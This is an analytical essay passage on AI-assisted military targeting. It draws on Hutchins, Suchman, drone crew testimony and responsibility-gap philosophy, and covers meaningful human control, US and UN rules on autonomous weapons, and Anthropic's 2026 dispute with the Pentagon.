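In the 1980s Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist who worked for a US Navy laboratory, went to sea to study how individual sailors think. He came to believe that the individual was the wrong unit to study. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) treats the whole navigation team, together with its instruments, as the system that does the thinking.

Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe navigation on a helicopter carrier that Hutchins calls the *Palau*. Near port, up to ten people fixed the ship's position, usually every three minutes. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, took the bearings of three landmarks through a telescopic sight and reported them by intercom. A recorder wrote the bearings down and read them aloud, and a plotter drew each one as a line on the chart, with the ship's position where the lines crossed. Another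 sailor measured the depth of the water. Nobody knew everything that was happening at any one moment. Latour, who reviewed Hutchins's book enthusiastically, took it to show that thinking consists of passing representations through different media, as when a bearing becomes a spoken number and then a pencil line.

The third landmark is used to reveal mistakes. Two lines will usually cross somewhere even if one is wrong, so two bearings give a position without showing whether there is an error. Three good bearings make a small triangle. If a sailor misreads the bearing of a lighthouse two nautical miles away by three degrees, that line moves by about 190 metres, and the plotter sees a large triangle.

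Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, found that ship navigation teams made surprisingly many errors and corrected nearly all of them. To catch an error, a sailor had to have access to the work, know what the result should look like, have attention to spare and see the task from a suitable perspective. The sailor at the sight often just read three digits off a scale, while the plotter had to think of them as a direction. The plotter had also done the more junior jobs earlier in his career, so he knew how people got them wrong. Some ships had an experienced navigator do no calculations and only watch for mistakes. Under the stress of a heavy workload, people made more errors and had less attention left for catching one another's.

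The major is less able to catch an error than the crew of the *Palau*. The outline, label and score all come from the same video, so they will agree even if the label is wrong. An independent check might come from a town register or from somebody who has bought bread there. She has also probably never labelled training images, so she doesn't know that the software tends to make mistakes over warm roofs.

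Adding people might not solve this. In Hutchins's computer simulations of groups, more communication was not always better, because groups that shared their views from the start could settle too quickly on one interpretation. If an analyst, a lawyer and the major all see "drone workshop" before they study the building, their agreement may be worth little more than one opinion.

Navigation is easier than targeting, however, because a ship's position has a right answer and the next fix comes three minutes later, while the major may never learn what the building was. By Hutchins's reasoning, a whole system of people and instruments would produce the finding that it is a workshop, but the *Palau*'s navigators never had to decide whether a finding justified killing a baker.

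### Two kinds of accuracy

An American officer who calls a strike accurate may mean that the weapon hit the target people chose, or that they chose a legitimate target. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University, argues in her 2020 article *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* that military claims conflate the two. She holds that no improvement in hitting chosen targets can make up for failures to choose legitimate ones.

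If the missile hits the chosen building 98 times in 100 and the label is right 87 times in 100, the force destroys a workshop in about 85 per cent of its strikes (0.98 × 0.87). A perfect missile would raise this to 87 per cent, but it would also raise the share of strikes that destroy some other kind of building from 12.7 to 13 per cent.

Suchman's larger concern is how people create the labels. In the early days of Project Maven, people sorted 150,000 images into 38 categories to train the first models. She asks what those categories were, and what made a vehicle an "ISIS pickup truck". If the major's software has categories for workshops, barracks and depots but none for bakeries, it can't identify a bakery, however clear the video. Software that looks for abnormal activity also needs a standard for normal activity, and working all night looks suspicious only if the standard is that everyone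 sleeps at night.

She calls the sensors, categories and trained observers together an "apparatus of recognition", and argues that it helps create the threats it is supposed to find. She cites a study by Jon Lindsay, who served with a special operations task force in western Iraq and found that its targeting process reinforced the unit's narrow view of the area and its preference for raids. A record of accuracy can arise in a similar way. If the force sees 100 ruins from the air and records 100 destroyed workshops, it has no errors on record, although at the major's score 13 of the ruins may have been something else.

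On this view, whoever drew up the categories made much of the decision about the bakery. Fitzgerald (2025), in *Death by Data*, takes up Suchman's argument and holds, much as Schwarz does about military screens, that turning life into data favours action. The major's screen fits this, since a van at night can put a building on her list, but nothing in the video will produce a message that she has no reason to strike anyone today.

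Suchman has stronger evidence that little is known about the people killed in strikes than that automation makes targeting worse. She cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's figures for American strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015, which list 3,341 people killed. Of these, 52 were known high-value targets, 190 were children and 534 were other civilians. The remaining 2,565, more than three-quarters, appear only as "other". This shows how little anyone could establish about most of the dead, but not that most of them were civilians. The figures end before Maven began, so they can't support her claim that automated analysis "can only" make such targeting worse. If Central Command's recent changes to Maven do help analysts recognise schools, that claim is too sweeping.

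### What drone crews see and feel

Edney-Browne (2017), in the journal *Krisis*, argues that the accounts of former drone crew members contradict many critics' assumption that screens make killing easier because the people on them seem unreal. In 2010, for example, Philip Alston, a UN investigator, warned that drone operators might develop a "PlayStation" mentality.

Drone crews sometimes watch one person for more than eight hours a day. Brandon Bryant recalled seeing targets drink tea with friends and play with their children. Matt Martin had already fired a missile when he realised that two boys on a bicycle were in its path, the younger one on the handlebars. After the missile killed them, he vividly remembered giving his sister rides on his own bicycle. Heather Linebaugh, who analysed the video, remembered constantly wondering whether a blurred object was a weapon or a shovel.

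Military surveys also found distress among crews. Between 2003 and 2011, about one in twelve of 709 American drone pilots received a mental-health diagnosis or counselling, a rate not significantly different from that of conventional pilots. In a 2012 study, 5 per cent of 670 drone pilots were at high risk of post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 1 per cent of 751 conventional pilots. A 2014 study found serious symptoms in 4.3 per cent of 1,084 drone operators, near the bottom of the range of 4 to 18 per cent for troops returning from battle.

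These rates don't measure how close crews felt to the people they watched. The studies attribute much of the distress to long hours and changing shifts, and crews may have hidden symptoms to protect their careers. The testimony is more direct, but it comes from a few people who left and chose to speak. Still, it is enough to refute the idea that a screen always creates distance. Edney-Browne suggests that people who follow their friends as dots on a phone map may find it easier to see a dot as a person, but nobody has yet tested this on crews.

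The philosopher Grégoire Chamayou distrusts accounts of operators' suffering because he thinks they make violence in which only one side can die seem heroic. His objection is a good reason to be careful about how armed forces use these accounts, but it doesn't show that they are false.

Crews may also feel closest to their own side. In 2010 American forces killed 23 unarmed Afghan civilians in Uruzgan province after a drone crew and others had watched them for signs of a threat to troops nearby. The geographer Derek Gregory, whom Suchman quotes, argues that video feeds make crews feel close to the troops on the ground, while the other people in view remain alien to them. Crews can hear their colleagues over the radio but cannot hear the people they are watching. Drawing partly on a former pilot's account, Ekbia (2017) concludes in *The "enhanced" warrior* that working with drones trains crews'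 perception in subtle ways that people miss when they talk of "enhanced" vision.

The major has a screen too, but she hasn't spent days watching the building. Bryant and Martin probably came to see the people on the screen as real mainly because they watched them for a long time and noticed small details. Software saves her those hours, but without them she has no chance to see a child come out with a loaf. The surveys of crews were all done before Maven, so they can't show what it is like to approve its nominations.

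### Do these theories excuse commanders?

Critics complain that this kind of work describes more than it judges. Ihde's account of a night sight is the same whether the soldier is defending a village or burning it. Rosenberger concedes that the approach Ihde founded is not an ethical theory and contains no account of rights. Ritter adds that its followers lack a clear rule for choosing which devices to study. They could therefore write at length about the yellow outline without examining the database behind it.

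Rosenberger replies that careful description can reveal harm and discrimination, which people can then judge by other standards. He adds that researchers who take this practical approach have a duty to use it in that way. He has a point, because nobody can object to a missing category until someone notices it is missing. A force could also try out the changes to the major's screen that these descriptions suggest.

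| Idea | Possible change | Sign that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Ihde: a reader sees only what the display includes | Show the second most likely label | Officers ask for more evidence when that label is civilian |
| Verbeek: the standard choice makes others look like refusals | Require a written reason to approve as well as to reject | Officers reject more of the wrong nominations |
| Latour: a forced delay can stand in for care | After the delay, ask who is likely to be inside | The answers match what later turns out to be true |
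| Hutchins: a separate bearing exposes errors | Add a source that doesn't depend on the video | Officers find more errors that instructors have planted |
| Suchman: the categories limit what anyone can find | Let specialists in civilian harm add categories | Visits on the ground find fewer civilian buildings among the ruins |

A more serious objection is that commanders could use a theory that spreads action across a network to avoid blame. Latour writes that "responsibility for action must be shared among the various actants." But a court can't punish software, and if forty people share the blame equally, perhaps none of them will face any consequences.

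Latour's defenders can reply that contributing to an action is different from being accountable for it. The camera contributed to the strike but can't be held accountable. The worker who labelled the training images may not have known what they were for. The general could have demanded a second source, raised the threshold or called off the strikes. Without a full account of who did what, an inquiry might stop at the major, because she pressed the button. Suchman also uses her analysis to widen the blame, arguing that talk of precision helps the American military deny its culpability.

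This answer works, but it relies on a standard of who had authority and what they ought to have known, which Latour's theory doesn't supply. Navies have long had such a standard. Ten people and their instruments produced each position on the *Palau*, but if the ship had run aground, the Navy would still have held its commanding officer accountable.

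## How can people govern and answer for systems faster than they are?

A navy can hold a captain accountable for a grounding because the captain could have checked the chart, questioned the plotter or slowed the ship. Some philosophers doubt that anyone has this kind of control over a machine that learns.

### Who answers for a machine's mistake?

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly blame someone for what a machine does only if that person knew enough about it, and had enough control over it, to prevent the harm. Engineers who write every rule of a program can in principle work out what it will do. But when a machine learns from data, its behaviour depends on patterns that neither its makers nor its operators can fully foresee. Matthias concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed for some harms, and that society would have to give up such machines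 or live with a "responsibility gap".

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow considered who could answer for deaths caused by autonomous weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Blaming the programmers would be unfair if they had warned the army that it would sometimes attack the wrong people. Blaming the commander who sent it out would also be unfair, because the commander didn't choose the target and couldn't have predicted the choice. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who aren't fully under adults' control or fully responsible for what they do. He thought using these weapons would be wrong because somebody must be able to answer for deaths in war.

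In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people can wrongly blame the nearest human operator when a complex system fails. The operator absorbs the blame, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, and this protects the system's reputation and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators, who had cut the flow of emergency cooling water. But a valve had stuck open, and the light on their panel showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close.

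An officer who approves an attack on a truck after looking at a label for a minute could easily end up in the same position. The officer's name is on the approval, but the engineer who set the threshold and the general who set the pace may not appear in the file.

Critics reply that the commander bears more responsibility than Sparrow allows. Someone who releases a weapon knowing that nobody can predict its targets has risked other people's lives and can be held responsible for taking that risk. Designers can be held responsible for defects they hid from the buyer or should have found. States are responsible for what their armed forces do and may owe compensation, even if no court convicts an individual.

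For present weapons, this reply closes most of the gap in moral blame. A Harpy drone homes in on radar signals, so an officer who launches one over a town knows what it will look for and can find out what else might emit such signals. The reply works less well in criminal law. War crimes usually require that a person meant to hit civilians or knew it would happen, although some courts have accepted recklessness. Careless people can therefore escape conviction even when no AI is involved. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its personnel but brought no criminal charges because it found none of them had known the building was a hospital. If software leaves officers knowing less about what they attack, it may also make them harder to convict.

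### What the law requires people to know

Under the law of war, people who plan, approve or carry out attacks have three main duties, which the 1977 Additional Protocol sets out. The United States and Israel haven't joined the protocol, but both accept the basic duties as customary law that binds every state.

| Duty | What it requires | What somebody has to know about the truck by the barn |
|---|---|---|
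| Distinction | Attack only fighters and military objects | What the truck is and who is using it |
| Proportionality | Don't attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage | Who is probably in the farmhouse, what the missile would do to it, and what the force gains by destroying this launcher now |
| Precaution | Do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce harm, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful | How good the evidence is, what other evidence is within reach, and what has changed since the approval |

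"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, and courts judge commanders by the information they had at the time, so speed can become an excuse. A ship's captain with eight seconds to decide can't feasibly consult another sensor. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes this natural shortage of time from one that commanders create by pressing staff to keep pace with software. It cites the reports from Gaza as an example of the second. A force that sets its own quota has a poor excuse if it says the quota left no time to check.

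Amoroso and colleagues also argue, more boldly, that Israel breached both distinction and proportionality. They say that because about 10 per cent of Lavender's names were reportedly wrong, Israel accepted the "virtual certainty" of attacking people who were not lawful targets. If each name has a 90 per cent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that 50 names are all right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one per cent, which supports the claim of virtual certainty.

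But the same reasoning would condemn almost any large campaign. With an error rate of only 1 per cent, the chance that 1,000 strikes include no mistake is about 1 in 23,000. A better test is whether staff could feasibly have found more of the mistakes before each attack. The twenty-second checks that several officers described, of people asleep at home, would probably fail this test too.

### Meaningful human control

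The British campaign group Article 36 proposed the idea of meaningful human control in 2013. It wanted to rule out cases where a person presses a button without understanding what will follow. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the best-known philosophical account of the idea, sets two conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system's behaviour changes when the relevant human reasons change. A commander wants to destroy launchers because they threaten the airfield, and to spare civilians. If men start unloading irrigation pipe and the software still rates the truck a launcher at 91 per cent, it isn't tracking those reasons. Engineers could test for tracking with pairs of videos that differ in one important fact, such as whether a child is standing by the truck, and count how often the output changes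 as it should.

Tracing means that the system's actions lead back to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

On this account, a person in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for human control. A ship's gun in automatic mode on the open sea could meet both the tracking and tracing conditions if it fires only at fast incoming objects and the captain who switched it on knows its faults. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the final say, but the computer's criteria were too broad to meet the tracking condition, and the crew's training was inadequate for tracing.

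Tracing is hard to achieve with a system like Maven, especially if the Pentagon keeps replacing its models. There may be no engineer or officer who understands both the model and the target. The Pentagon might have to train some officers on each new model's faults and give them the power to refuse the targets it nominates.

Tracking raises the question of whose reasons count. If a high command is willing to kill up to 20 civilians to reach one junior fighter, software that applies this limit exactly is tracking the command's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the relevant *moral* reasons, which excludes plain cruelty, but people can still disagree about which other reasons are relevant. Their conditions are more useful for showing that a force has lost control of its software than for showing that it is using the software for bad ends.

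### Extending control to advice

Most of this debate has concerned autonomous weapons. Amoroso and colleagues want to extend the requirement to decision-support systems, whose users may lack the means to decide well. In their view, people have to catch the machine's failures, answer for the results and act as moral agents. They therefore ask that decision-makers be able to assess whether the software's information is true, consider its recommendations carefully, foresee the likely effects of following them, and reject bad advice.

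The hardest case that Amoroso and colleagues discuss is nuclear early warning. Supporters of AI hope that software will detect launches sooner and give leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that people would have to spend the time saved on checking the software, and might need more time than it saved.

The rarity of nuclear attacks strengthens their point. Suppose, using invented figures, that software looks for launches once a minute and raises a false alarm once in a million looks. At about 526,000 looks a year, it would raise a false alarm roughly every two years. If the chance of a real attack in any year is one in a thousand, false alarms would outnumber real ones by about 500 to one. No leader could responsibly act on such an alarm without checking it. The law is also unclear on whether an honest mistake would excuse a state that fired back at an attack that wasn't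 happening.

But older warning systems need checking too, as Petrov's did. AI would leave leaders with less time only if checking its warnings took longer than the time it saved. This could happen if nobody can tell which part of the data triggered an alarm.

Amoroso and colleagues also think that how organisations assign blame encourages deference. An officer who wrongly overrides the software can expect personal blame, while one who follows bad advice can blame the software. Elish's cases suggest that the public may blame the officer anyway, but the officer's promotion depends on superiors. A force could change this incentive by protecting officers who reject a nomination for good reasons, even if the target later turns out to be real.

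They also propose designing software that slows people down before high-stakes decisions, settling in advance who is responsible for what, and training officers to question outputs, though the experimental evidence for such training is still thin. They would prefer a binding treaty but accept national military manuals as second best.

### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that control is the wrong aim because it assumes machines with little autonomy and a person who manages their every step, which would stop armed forces from benefiting as machines become more capable. The paper's alternative builds on mission command, an approach that goes back to the Prussian army. Commanders state the purpose of an operation, the result they want and the risks they will accept, and let subordinates work out how to achieve it.

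An officer using this approach might order a group of drones to stop launchers from firing on the airfield until dusk, stay out of the village and attack nothing within 200 metres of a house. The officer would then watch the results and change the orders if necessary.

This account is realistic about what people can do when they have no time to approve each shot. But commanders can give human subordinates wide discretion partly because those subordinates understand the purpose of an order, can refuse it and can face trial. Campbell's decision not to fire on the tanks in Somalia showed the kind of initiative that mission command relies on. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No" to whether machines can meet several of mission command's principles.

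Their complaint about control also applies poorly to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version, which doesn't require anyone to manage every step. An officer who sets sensible limits, knows where the drones tend to fail and accepts responsibility for them could meet both standards. The proposals differ more in emphasis, because "control" draws attention to machines that do too much and "command" to officers who interfere too much.

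### Judging before, during and after

People can exercise judgement before a system acts, while it acts or afterwards. The timing affects which mistakes they can catch and how much tempo they lose.

Limits set beforehand are the main option when a system acts too fast for anyone to intervene. According to the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, people who use these weapons probably won't know who or what they will strike. Limits on target type, area and duration reduce that uncertainty. Roughly,

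expected mistakes = *d* × *A* × *t* × *f*

where *d* is the number of harmless lookalikes that the weapon comes across per square kilometre per hour, *A* is the area, *t* is the time in hours and *f* is the share of lookalikes it attacks. Suppose a drone searches 40 square kilometres for two hours, comes across one tractor per square kilometre every two hours, and mistakes 2 per cent of them for launchers. It will make 0.8 mistaken attacks on average. Halving both the area and the time cuts this to 0.2. Restricting the drone to radars that are transmitting might bring *d* close to zero. These limits cost no time during an attack, but the drone has to let a launcher go if it drives out of the area, and limits that suited Monday may be wrong on Tuesday.

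While a system is acting, people can either approve each attack or veto the ones they object to. The officer with 480 trucks a day has time to examine only 24 properly. If every attack needs approval, the other 456 wait, but if attacks go ahead unless somebody objects, the force may strike them all without anyone having looked. A veto is therefore a poor safeguard when a system produces more outputs than people can examine, and works best when a supervisor watches a few slow actions.

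A deliberate delay need not reduce the number of strikes a force can make. If a force holds every attack on a building for an hour after approval, it can still make 340 strikes a day, each an hour later. Requiring more review from the same staff, by contrast, can reduce that number. The delay does little good unless somebody uses the hour to look at fresh video or ask a specialist in civilian harm. It would be absurd against an incoming missile, and a truck may drive away before the hour is up.

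Reviewing strikes afterwards comes too late for the people already hit, but it can protect others. Investigators can handle large numbers of strikes by checking a sample. If 2 per cent of strikes hit the wrong target, a random sample of 150 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. For the review to prevent further mistakes, investigators have to be able to recognise the error, and commanders have to be willing to stop similar attacks until engineers or analysts have corrected its cause.

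| Arrangement | If the system is too fast | If outputs are too many | Cost in tempo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | Best option, if conditions stay as expected | Useful, especially a cap on nominations | None during an attack, but some targets escape |
| Approval of each attack | Too slow | Works if unchecked targets wait | Review time for every target |
| Veto | Works only if there is time to understand the alert | Weak, because unchecked attacks go ahead | None unless somebody objects |
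| Deliberate delay | Unusable against incoming fire | Useful if staff look again | Each strike comes later, but there can be as many |
| Review afterwards | Can improve the settings for next time | Useful on a random sample | None unless commanders pause for the results |

A force that faces both problems can combine these measures. It might let software act at once against incoming missiles, require approval for everything else, and cap nominations at 24 for each officer on a shift. The cap would slow operations the most, so commanders would be tempted to lift it.

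### American rules

Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, mainly governs the judgements people make before a weapon is used. It requires realistic testing, and it requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Some supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks don't need the senior review, and the deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

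In June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That period ended by the end of September, and the government had published no new version by late that month, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report by China's Xinhua news agency that relays The Washington Post. It is therefore unclear how the directive will change, though the Trump administration has pressed the armed forces to adopt AI faster.

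The directive is about weapons, so it gives little guidance on how long an officer should spend on a target that software has nominated. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September addressed this weakness. Oliverio reports a warning that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate. This is a matter of law as well as good practice, because the duty of precaution requires people to verify targets. A hearing cannot impose binding rules, so Congress would have to pass a law, such as the proposed extension of the directive to targeting software.

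### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts that conducts the talks, covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A system such as Maven would fall outside that definition as long as an officer approves each attack.

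The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, their chair told a United Nations meeting. American and Russian diplomats had pushed for deep cuts on the last day. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the final text no longer required people to review targets selected by AI. 谭 reports that it also dropped requirements for systems to behave predictably and reliably and for users to consider ethics. Both countries brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. Several of the deleted provisions resembled ones in the Pentagon's directive.

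Member states met again in Geneva in November to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal weakened during the talks. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to negotiate an "instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

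The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide later whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

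Russia is right that distinction, proportionality and precaution already apply to every weapon. But these duties don't specify how large an area an autonomous weapon may search or how well its user must understand it, which a treaty could do.

Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. A group of governments did this in 1997, when they agreed a ban on anti-personnel mines without the United States, Russia or China. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a standard, but it wouldn't bind the armed forces with the most advanced of these weapons. Rivalry discourages countries from signing such treaties as well as from restraining themselves, and some states have recently left the mine ban because they feared Russia.

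### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, a private company, tried to set its own limits on military use of its technology. In July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. In later talks over how the military could use its Claude models, it asked for assurances that they would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

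In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued in March, calling the designation retaliation for its refusal to allow unrestricted military use.

Anthropic went to two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers, and the courts reached different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had acted illegally. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) quotes her finding that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" and had no articulable reason to believe it would sabotage its model. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The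 Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider the continued use of Claude in its systems a national-security risk. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. By then the Pentagon had already moved Maven to other models.

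The Pentagon's main argument is that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations, according to *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026). This concern is serious because a commander can't stop in the middle of a battle to ask what a contract permits, and voters can't remove a company's managers as they can a government. But the people who build a model may know best where it fails, and "all lawful purposes" is a weak limit while governments are still arguing about what the law requires of autonomous weapons. A supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard too, since OpenAI was ready to replace Anthropic the same day.

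The condition on weapons would have done little to limit the number of targets, because it concerned fully autonomous weapons and Claude was part of Maven, where officers approve the attacks. Even if the Pentagon had accepted the condition in full, staff could still have used Claude to help nominate a thousand targets in a day.
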